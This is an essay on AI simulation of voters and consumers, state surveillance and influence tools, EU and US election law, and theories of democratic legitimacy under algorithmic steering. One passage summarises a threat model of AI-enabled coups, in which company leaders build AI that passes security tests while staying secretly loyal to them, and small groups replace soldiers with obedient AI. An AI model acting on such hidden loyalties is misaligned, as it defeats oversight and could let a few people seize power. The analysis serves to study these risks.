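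AI companies can also watch for customers who use their models to steer other people. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that Chinese-speaking users had asked ChatGPT for slogans and cartoons criticising Donald Trump's trade and technology policies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026). OpenAI could detect these requests because they passed through its own computers.

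### Companies that sell simulated people

Simile, based in Palo Alto, California, builds simulated consumers for businesses to survey in place of real ones. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in July 2026 at a $2 billion valuation, less than six months after raising $100 million. Simile says it aims to model all eight billion people on earth.

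Simile's method comes from research at Stanford University, where the company's founders helped to simulate 1,052 real Americans. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, explains that researchers interviewed each person for about two hours and gave the interviews to a language model. The simulated people matched the real people's survey answers about 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. Simile now claims 85% to 99% accuracy, but a client can't interpret those figures without knowing which questions Simile asked and how well a simple baseline would have done. Clients also have good reason to ask for an independent test, because the Pew Research Center found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly.

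The AI startup Aaru builds simulated people from data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records, according to *21-year-old AI startup cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026). Aaru's clients include McDonald's, the drug company Bayer and the accounting firm EY. In December 2025 some investors bought shares at a price that valued Aaru at $1 billion, more than 100 times its annual revenue, while others paid less.

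Aaru's record is mixed. The company reports that its simulation of a New York mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count, but one close result may be luck. Huxiu notes that Aaru got the 2024 presidential election wrong. Aaru cofounder Ned Koh cites an EY survey in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%. The figure in Aaru's simulation was about 40%, which was much closer but still 10 to 20 points too high.

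Huxiu, by contrast, treats the close match between Aaru's results and EY's original research as a success. A simulation can be useful by reproducing a survey cheaply or by correcting what people say about themselves, but it can't do both on the same question. A client therefore needs to know which to expect before relying on the answer.

Neither company can reach the public itself, so any power it has to steer people depends on its clients. In autumn 2025, CVS Health, which runs a large chain of American pharmacies, used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to work out how to get its patients to take their medicine. A political campaign could similarly use a simulation to discard weak messages before testing the rest on voters. It would then need fewer people for its trials, but only if the simulation could predict how much each message would change people's minds. A simulation that accurately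 estimates people's current opinions may not be able to do this.

Simulated people are also becoming plentiful. According to Huxiu, MatrAIx, a project led by Harvard and MIT, has created 8.3 billion personas with 1,290 characteristics each. In controlled tests, the AI playing a persona stuck to its profile 91.5% of the time, but this doesn't show whether a real person with the same profile would act that way. For Simile and Aaru, good data about real people are therefore likely to be a more lasting advantage than the ability to generate simulated people.

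### How China uses these tools

Much of the evidence on how states use AI for political control comes from China's public purchasing records and from leaks at two Chinese companies. The purchasing records are the strongest evidence of actual use. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies, and compared local purchases with news reports of protests and other unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

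To find out whether the technology reduced unrest, the researchers could not simply compare places that had more of it with places that had less, because police bought it where unrest was common. They looked instead at weather that makes unrest more likely, which the police can't control. With each quantity measured in standard deviations, and purchases measured from their average, the basic estimate was

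effect of such weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × past purchases

The weather had about a quarter less effect in areas where past purchases were one standard deviation above average. A similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by more than half. Facial recognition bought by public bodies other than the police made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments buying more technology.

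The estimate is imprecise, and its basic version is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The measure of unrest depends on news reports, which the authorities can censor, although Beraja and colleagues found similar results for several kinds of event. They caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability. Their study is good evidence that AI can help a state suppress unrest, but facial recognition does this by identifying people, which doesn't require forecasting what the population will do.

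Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, hoped to make such forecasts about individuals. In leaked minutes and progress reports, its researchers discussed using language models to combine people's locations, contacts and browsing histories, and to predict what people they considered harmful would do next. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) concludes that the accuracy of these systems remains unclear. In 2024 a shortage of advanced chips seems to have pushed Geedge towards simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein, who want stricter American controls on chip exports, point out that even inaccurate predictions can increase repression, because officials may punish harmless people and frighten others into silence. Geedge has also exported its monitoring systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

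The other leak came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and sells tools for monitoring and influencing public opinion. The 399 leaked pages describe AI personas tailored to win the trust of particular people and contain files on at least 117 members of the US Congress, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. GoLaxy denied the allegations.

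Leaked documents about a Chinese surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan are better evidence of monitoring than of successful persuasion. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation. The article describes a database of about 23 million household registration records, a number roughly equal to Taiwan's population. It also describes a weekly report, from about six weeks before Taiwan's 2024 election, on 634,448 pieces of online content.

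Other passages only set out plans, such as creating at least 100 virtual personas and sorting public figures into hardliners, friends, swing and neutral groups. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. The company lists a military unit responsible for psychological operations among its clients, but Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. None of these analyses measured whether GoLaxy's accounts changed anyone's opinion.

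*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) also shows that GoLaxy is one of many firms competing to sell monitoring and commenting systems to thousands of Chinese government offices. Most of these systems still depend on human operators, and fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating convincing accounts on Facebook and complained of limited funding. In China, its government clients can also censor their opponents, but on foreign platforms they generally have to compete with them.

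### Whether rulers could stop needing their citizens

Even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken this constraint on all governments, including democratic ones:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers, police, officials and voluntary obedience to the law.
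2. Citizens can withhold this cooperation, which gives them influence beyond their votes.
3. AI could come to produce most of a country's income and do most of the work of administration, policing and war.
4. Rulers would then lose less by ignoring their citizens, even if elections continued.

A government could end up with less reason to listen to the public without anyone plotting against democracy. It might automate its tax office to save money and its army to keep up with a rival, and notice the effect only later.

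Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its taxpayers. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman share a good deal of their oil income with their citizens but give them little say in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, uses the same comparison but wrongly claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. The actual situation supports the argument better than poverty would, because it shows that people can be fairly comfortable and still have little power. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money.

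*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster way for a small group to stop depending on others. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that pass security tests but are secretly loyal to them. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues wrote that this would take AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but no country has replaced its army with AI systems.

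Neither argument depends much on predicting populations. Kulveit and colleagues mention prediction mainly as a way for a state to stop unrest before it grows large enough to pressure the government. AI could still replace taxpayers and officials if such predictions were poor, whereas a state with perfect predictions but no automation would still need police officers willing to make the arrests. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to help plotters with strategy and persuasion, but the plotters' main advantage would be needing fewer people to join them.

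Evidence that a state can already do without some of its workers would therefore support the argument more than better forecasts would. In a modest example, Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Ohlberg, however, reports that China still relies on 20 million part-time volunteers to post propaganda comments online. Even an automated state would depend on whoever built and maintained its AI, although that might be a few companies rather than millions of citizens.

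### What limits the concentration of power

A company has less power to steer people who can easily switch to a similar service from a competitor, and switching chatbots is easier than leaving a social network. Auditors can also compare answers from several chatbots and investigate any that stand out.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let small campaigns and researchers use capable AI without a large company's permission. They are just as useful to propagandists. GoLaxy claims that DeepSeek's models have improved its monitoring, and OpenAI has described a Chinese influence operation that ran DeepSeek and other models on local computers, where an American company could not see the requests. But open-weight models give many more people the ability to write persuasive messages than the ability to deliver them. The operation OpenAI described still needed at least hundreds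 of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Rival campaigns can answer each other's arguments, but they depend on platforms to deliver the answers.

Anyone can look up polls and betting odds, so a company gains little from its own election forecast unless it is much better than those. But campaigns and platforms usually keep the results of their trials private, so there is no comparable public source on which messages change votes.

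None of this would help much against an army of loyal machines. To guard against one, Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the ban also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU.

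A chatbot that secretly used false claims to frighten people away from voting might break this rule, but one that openly argued for a policy probably would not. Yet open argument moved people much further than covert persuasion in Velez's experiment. It is also unclear whether a changed vote would count as significant harm.

The ban took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it did not apply until August 2026. National authorities can now order a company to correct or withdraw an illegal system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. Many governments were slow to prepare. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points,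 the Commission's list included only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Regulators have had too little time to establish how far the ban applies to politics.

Since August 2026, the EU has also required AI systems to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and companies to mark AI-generated content, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* object that a label doesn't show whether a message is manipulative, and that people may find a labeled message persuasive anyway.

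The EU's AI Act classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements, but in 2026 the EU postponed the main ones. The high-risk category also excludes tools that help organise a campaign if voters don't see their output. A campaign that used simulated voters only for planning might therefore avoid the requirements even after they take effect.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisements must carry a label and disclose who paid for them. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as race or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertisements in the three months before a vote. These rules would forbid much of the targeting that Kim and colleagues studied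 in the 2016 US election.

The regulation's most visible effect was that Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, before any fines were issued. That made paid microtargeting harder but left campaigns more dependent on unpaid posts, whose reach the platforms control through their algorithms. The regulation does not govern how a platform ranks ordinary posts, and it probably doesn't cover a chatbot's opinions unless a political sponsor is behind them.

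The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating ranking. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate. They must also disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations, offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. A platform that secretly favoured a candidate would probably break these rules. But the platform itself makes the first assessment of its risks, and the strictest duties don't apply to smaller services.

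The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok under the Digital Services Act in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election amid allegations of a coordinated campaign on the platform. A year later it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The archive and the data are among the few means outsiders have of detecting attempts to steer voters, although the fine was not for steering voters.

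### Limits on publishing polls

Some countries restrict public forecasts because they might influence voters. France bans the publication of new polls on election day and the day before, with fines of up to €75,000, and Italy bans it for the last 15 days of a campaign. These laws don't stop parties from commissioning private polls, so campaigns may briefly know more than voters do.

The bans are also easy to evade. Belgian and Swiss news sites have published early estimates of French results, and Italian websites have disguised polls as reports on horse races. AI simulations of voters may create a larger loophole. French law defines a poll as a survey that questions a sample of the population, so a forecast based on simulated voters may not count as one. Prediction market prices don't fit the definition.

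### The United States

The United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections, Bode and Groome reported in November 2026. Lia Merivaki, a researcher they quote, advises state and local governments to make their own rules, but this leaves voters with different protection depending on where they live.

Older laws still apply to some of the same conduct. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million under rules against falsifying a caller's number, which would not have applied if he had used a chatbot instead.

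Many states have passed laws against deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video of candidates. These laws do not address accurate arguments, ranking or private simulations of the electorate. Some have failed in court, including two California laws on election deepfakes that a federal judge struck down in August 2025.

Congress would face similar obstacles if it tried to regulate how platforms rank political posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects at least some of a platform's decisions about which posts to display. A law requiring platforms to disclose their experiments might have a better chance of surviving in court than one dictating what they show, though companies could challenge a disclosure law too.

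## What steering does to democratic legitimacy

Imagine two countries that each hold a referendum on a new road toll. In both, support for the toll rises from 49% of voters at the start of the campaign to 51% in the vote. In the first country, the toll's supporters campaign under their own names and its opponents answer them. In the second, the owners of a platform that most voters use want the toll to pass, so they forecast which posts will win voters over and quietly rank those posts higher. Both tolls become law, and drivers who voted against them have to pay.

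The platform's two-point effect is an assumption, and it is larger than the estimated effect of the covert chatbot that argued about basic income. But because the shift is the same size in both countries, anyone who thinks only the second result lacks authority has to base that view on how the shift came about. Political philosophers have at least four accounts of what gives a collective decision authority over the people who opposed it, and the accounts lead to different conclusions about the platform.

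### Equal influence

In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the principle that people should have equal shares of effective power over their society, unless inequality leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. He argues that people need what he calls informational power as well as equal votes. This includes the abilities to work out how politics affects their interests and aims and to spread information to others. He compares a voter who lacks the first ability to someone who owns a car but can't drive it and has nowhere to go.

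Christiano explains the inequality with a simple model. People stop looking for information when they expect the effort to outweigh the benefit, so they pick up most of what they know about politics without looking for it, at school, at work or from friends. He imagines a society of employers and employees. Employers have to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they mostly talk to other employers. Employees follow orders and learn little about either subject, which makes them less able to recognise a misleading message, though they are no less intelligent. Better-off people also pay for most political communication, and their interests often differ from those of the people who receive it.

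The tuned ranking is objectionable on this account because no ordinary voter has anything like the platform's power to spread information. It is more objectionable if the voters who switched were mostly people with little free information. The open campaign could be objectionable for the same reason. If one rich donor paid for advertising in favor of the toll and the toll's opponents could not afford to reply, influence would be unequal even though nobody hid anything.

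Christiano's remedies therefore include stronger unions and more democratic workplaces, not only changes to algorithms. He cites research in which union members knew more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs. He calls his argument "extremely speculative" because researchers had only begun to study how algorithms affect politics.

### Freedom from domination

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), Philip Pettit argues that good results are not enough to justify a state's power over its citizens, because the subjects of a kind dictator still depend on the dictator's goodwill. He gives the example of the British Parliament, which in 1766 repealed a hated tax on its American colonies but declared that it still had full power to make laws for them. The declaration enraged the colonists despite the repeal.

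Pettit's own condition is that citizens share equally in controlling the state, through a system of influence that is equally open to everyone and holds the state to limits everyone is ready to accept. This control is strong enough to pass his "tough luck" test if people who lose under a fair system can regard the result as they would bad weather, without resenting anyone for imposing it. An opponent of the toll could take this view after the open campaign, provided she had the same chance as anyone else to influence the result, but not after learning about the tuned ranking, because the platform's owners had decided she should lose.

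Pettit writes about states, so his theory has to be extended to cover a private platform. He counts deception and manipulation as interference, and wants safeguards against any elite that gains special influence over elected representatives. By the same reasoning, a company that can sway referendums has taken some of the control that citizens are supposed to share.

Pettit's theory also applies to a platform that has built the forecasts and tested the ranking but never used them in a referendum. In his view, voters are already dominated if the owners could tilt the result whenever they liked. Christiano comes close to agreeing, because he describes manipulation as the use of a superior power that already violates political equality. Under the other two accounts, voters have no complaint until the company acts.

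How serious this unused power is depends on how much of it the company has. In Pettit's theory, a person or organisation dominates others only if it can interfere without significant harm to itself, so a platform that would lose its users or face a ruinous fine if caught has less of this power. Performative power is a suitable measure because it includes changes that a firm could cause but never has. If a platform's performative power over votes is close to zero, voters have little unused power to fear, but if it is large, politicians may treat the company gently to avoid having that power used against them.

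### Freedom from hidden manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion offers people reasons and coercion takes away their options, but in both cases they usually know what is happening. A manipulated person may pursue goals she did not choose, for reasons she would not accept as her own.

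One view is that manipulating someone harms her even if it also helps her, although a large enough benefit can justify it, as when manipulation is the only way to save her life. Its proponents extend the argument to elections, which societies value because they believe people can make independent decisions.

The tuned ranking fits this definition if it works by exploiting a weakness, such as a tendency to trust whatever appears first. The open campaign mostly does not. The definition also separates how wrong an influence is from how strong it is. The chatbot that argued openly about basic income changed far more minds than the covert one, but only the covert one might count as manipulation.

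Other philosophers dispute that secrecy is essential to manipulation, including Michael Klenk in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021). In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023), he argues that explaining an algorithm to people can itself manipulate them. For instance, a platform might publish a particular explanation of its ranking because it reassures users, without caring whether it helps them understand. Klenk holds that manipulators are indifferent in this way. Christiano rejects a version of this view because someone can manipulate with regret, wishing that good reasons would have worked.

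Another difficulty is that most philosophers who work on manipulation think it requires an intention to get someone to do something, and Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* points out that algorithms don't seem to have any intentions. Suppose nobody at the platform cared about the toll, but the company trained its ranking to keep people watching, and videos in favour of the toll happened to do that best. The result would shift by the same two points, but under Susser and colleagues' definition nobody would have manipulated anyone. Christiano's broader definition also covers effects that the influencer did not intend but welcomes. For Pettit, the owners' power to choose a different ranking matters whether or not they thought about the referendum.

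*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) argues that critics focus too much on what a company does to each user. The effect on one person may be trivial even when the total is large, so no individual voter has much to complain about. The paper argues that the deeper problem is legitimacy, and that a society has to decide together how its digital systems should distribute power. This argument fits the accidental shift better than looking for a manipulator does.

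### The quality of the decision

Epistemic democrats value democracy at least partly because it tends to produce good decisions. The classic argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the better option, and voters decide independently, the majority in a large electorate will almost always be right.

Suppose the toll is a bad idea and 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of recognizing this. The majority will reject the toll about 98% of the time. If something lowers each voter's chance by two points, to 49%, the majority will reject it only about 2% of the time.

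By the same theorem, if the toll is a good idea, a platform that raises support for it improves the decision, and an honest campaign against it would make the decision worse. If we consider only this referendum, secrecy and inequality matter only if they lead voters to the wrong answer.

The platform looks worse over many votes. Condorcet's jury theorem depends on voters making independent mistakes, and a platform that pushes them all in the same direction leads them to make the same mistake whenever its owners are wrong. Open campaigns also influence many people at once, but their opponents argue against them, which gives voters a chance to find the mistakes.

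Pettit denies that reliable judgment alone can justify power, because it would then also justify rule by a well-informed dictator. He associates the idea with David Estlund's book *Democratic Authority*, but Estlund warns against assuming that whoever knows best is entitled to rule. An epistemic democrat can therefore care about good decisions and still reject the platform's help.

### Why influence alone cannot void a result

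The political scientist Lisa Disch challenges an assumption behind many complaints about steering. She writes that the usual expectation that representatives respond to what their constituents want presupposes that citizens "form and fix their preferences" before they have anything to do with politics (quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?*, 2022). Research has found instead that preferences depend heavily on context. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), Disch attributes this apparent problem to scholars' expectations rather than to a defect in mass democracy. Parties, leaders and movements help people discover what they want and who else wants it.

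Disch does not regret this. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she says people want to control their representatives but also want them to be creative. Representatives who only did as they were told would never suggest anything their constituents had not already thought of.

If Disch is right, years of speeches, news reports and conversations had already shaped the opinions of the 49% who supported the toll at the start. The platform also had no neutral ranking to return to, since even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours people who post often. If influence alone were enough to void a result, every past election would be invalid too.

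This defeats the simplest objection to the tuned ranking but does not justify it. To tell legitimate representation from manipulation, Disch proposes judging a political system by its reflexivity, which is roughly how far it encourages people to object to the ways others represent them and takes those objections into account. The open campaign does fairly well by this standard, because its opponents can quote its claims and dispute them. The tuned ranking does badly, since voters don't know there is anything to object to.

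Disch's approach makes it harder to say what manipulation distorts, because it leaves no original preference to compare with the final vote. Researchers could still tell voters how the platform had tuned its ranking and ask whether they stood by their votes. If most of those who had switched said yes, the objection that their decisions were not their own would be weaker, though the platform would have as much power as before.

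### Secrecy, inequality and the chance to object

The table varies one feature of the example at a time and shows which objections apply. It leaves out the quality of the decision, which depends on which side was right.

| What happens | Unequal influence | Domination | Hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaign, both sides well funded | No | No | No |
| Open campaign, one side far richer | Yes | Possibly | No |
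| Platform secretly tunes its ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform announces that it favours the toll, but nobody can answer or leave | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Platform could tune its ranking but never does | Arguably | Yes | No |
| Citizens set the ranking rules together and can change them | No | No | No |

Secrecy can't be the whole difference. Campaigns routinely keep their plans secret without casting doubt on the election result, and a platform that announced its bias would still be objectionable if nobody could do anything about it. Susser and colleagues also think a bare notice is inadequate, because to resist manipulation people need to know who is influencing them, how and why.

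Inequality can't be the whole difference either, because some people always have more money, time or talent for politics than others. If that alone voided a result, very few results would be valid.

The lack of any way to contest the influence explains more than secrecy does. People could contest neither the secret bias nor the announced one, and secrecy matters because nobody can answer an argument without knowing that someone has made it. But Christiano would rightly object that a formal right to reply does little for people who can't afford to use it or don't know enough to see the need. The better test is whether opponents had a real chance to discover the influence, answer it and change the rules that allowed it. Both secrecy and extreme inequality can deprive them of that chance.

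### Whether the toll still binds

If a journalist reveals the tuned ranking a month after the referendum, a driver who opposes the toll might still have to pay it while campaigning for a new vote. This follows from Pettit's theory, which separates the legitimacy of a state from the duty to obey a particular law. That duty depends mainly on whether the law is reasonably fair and helps people coordinate. If citizens of a legitimate state oppose its laws, their duty is to do so within the system, through the courts, the media, protest, elections or civil disobedience.

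One tainted referendum also does not make the state illegitimate. Pettit accepts that a law can be illegitimate because it breached the system of control, while the state remains legitimate as long as such breaches are isolated and, ideally, correctable. If the platform tilted every vote and no court or regulator could stop it, the state's legitimacy would be in doubt.

A court asked to annul the referendum could establish that the company had changed its ranking, but nobody can observe how the same people would have voted without the change. An estimate that it shifted the vote by two points might have a margin of error of three. If the court demanded certainty, it could never hold a platform accountable. But if it accepted mere suspicion, the losers of every close vote would demand another one, and judges would gain a power over elections that could itself be a form of domination. A sensible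 court would look for clear evidence that the company tuned its ranking and ask whether the plausible effect was larger than the margin of victory.

If the toll had passed by 60% to 40%, the two points would not have changed the outcome, and the case for a new vote would be weak. But the company would have treated the voters it manipulated just as badly, and it would still have the power to decide a closer vote. Whether to punish the company is therefore a separate decision from whether to annul the vote.

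### Predicting a vote instead of holding one

A third country holds no referendum. Its government uses a model to predict how everyone would vote, the model predicts 51% in favour, and the government introduces the toll. Even if the model is right about every voter, the government knows only what people want, and they have not authorised it to act. Similarly, a bank may be certain that a customer would accept a loan, but she doesn't owe it anything until she signs the agreement.

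Replacing a referendum with a prediction takes the decision away from voters and leaves the government in control of the question, the timing and whether to act on the answer. In the first two countries, a perfect model would have shown 49% support at the start of the campaign and 51% at the end, so a government could have got either result by choosing when to run the model. If people form their views partly through campaigning, as Disch argues, cancelling the campaign also removes part of the process that would have formed those views.

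Pettit considers an extreme version of this idea, a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything its citizens might wish. He rejects it partly because he thinks the robot could not keep up with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their interests. Better models may weaken that objection, but they would not affect his other one, that somebody has to decide whether to install the robot and whether to keep it. Unless citizens can reopen those decisions, later generations will live under the will of the people who installed it.

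A citizen might still authorise a machine to vote for her. Pettit describes someone who wants to stop taking impulsive weekend trips abroad, so she gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, he interferes with her plans, but on her terms. A personal voting agent could be acceptable for the same reason if the citizen had chosen it, could check its decisions and could take back her vote at any time. The last condition is essential because people can freely enter an arrangement that leaves them at someone else's mercy, as in Pettit's example of a contract to become a slave.

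The models in the Brazilian experiment used short profiles to predict strangers' choices, so the experiment shows at most that an agent might be accurate. Each citizen would still have to authorise the agent. And if one company ran millions of these agents, it could change the result of an election by altering the software, which would give it more direct power than the owners of the tuned ranking had.

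### Acting on a simulated public that is wrong

*Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), an opinion article in a magazine for campaign professionals, describes a study that compared simulated answers with a long-running academic survey of American voters. Of the relationships estimated from the simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those in the real survey, and nearly a third of the ones that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A party that relied on such data might believe a policy appealed to older voters when it put them off.

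Errors like this can hide a minority's views without making the national figures look wrong. Suppose 35% of a group that makes up 5% of the population supports the toll, but a model estimates 65%. Verasight found errors this large for some small groups in its first experiment. The mistake raises the national estimate by just 1.5 points, so an official who checked only the total might never notice it. The group would then appear to have consented to a policy that most of its members oppose, and its objections would have less influence than anyone else's.

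Politicians often misjudge the public without AI, but they tend to make different mistakes, and their constituents can correct them at meetings and in letters. If every party uses the same few models to simulate voters, all of them may make the same mistake, and the simulated voters can't object if a politician misrepresents the public. Disch's defence of creative representation depends on real people being able to object.

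Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that leaders who ask AI about public opinion and repeat its answer to the public could create a political reality with something artificial at its core (interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas, 2026). This would be a form of performative prediction, and it could have the same bandwagon effect as a published poll.

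*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to help political parties avoid such mistakes. It concentrates on focus groups, in which six to ten people discuss a subject while researchers watch how their views develop. Language models are poor substitutes for these people because they tend to agree too readily, which creates a false consensus, and they drift away from the characters they are supposed to play. In one earlier study, models assigned to opposing political camps both moved towards the model's usual opinions. Models also reproduce common views better than rare ones, so minority opinions tend to disappear.

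The rules depend on the purpose of the research and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

| Purpose | Stakes | Minimum the party should use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how people form their views together | Any | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing messages or scenarios | Internal brainstorming | Simulated voters, even without data on real ones |
| Comparing messages or scenarios | Decisions that are easy to reverse | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably checked with people |
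| Comparing messages or scenarios | Advertising and other high-stakes decisions | Simulations corrected with people's answers, then a test on real voters |

The table rests on the principle that a party may use a simulation to decide what to test but never what to endorse. Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an invented campaign in which simulated swing voters prefer one message but real ones respond more strongly to another. The example explains the rules but is not evidence that they work, and nobody has yet shown that parties that follow them understand voters better.

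Some uses would be wrong however accurate the simulation was. Novelli and colleagues would forbid parties to simulate a rival's supporters to design attacks on that rival, refine messages meant to keep particular groups from voting, or perfect disinformation. They admit that someone would have to enforce these rules.

Even a party with good intentions could misuse the technology. Because simulations are cheap, one faction could keep running them until it got the answer it wanted, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". They suggest having different people commission and interpret a simulation, and letting others in the party demand a human focus group. They also expect parties that rely on simulations for several elections to lose the skill of listening to real voters, including the ability to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. Such a party would find it harder to notice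 when its simulated voters were wrong.
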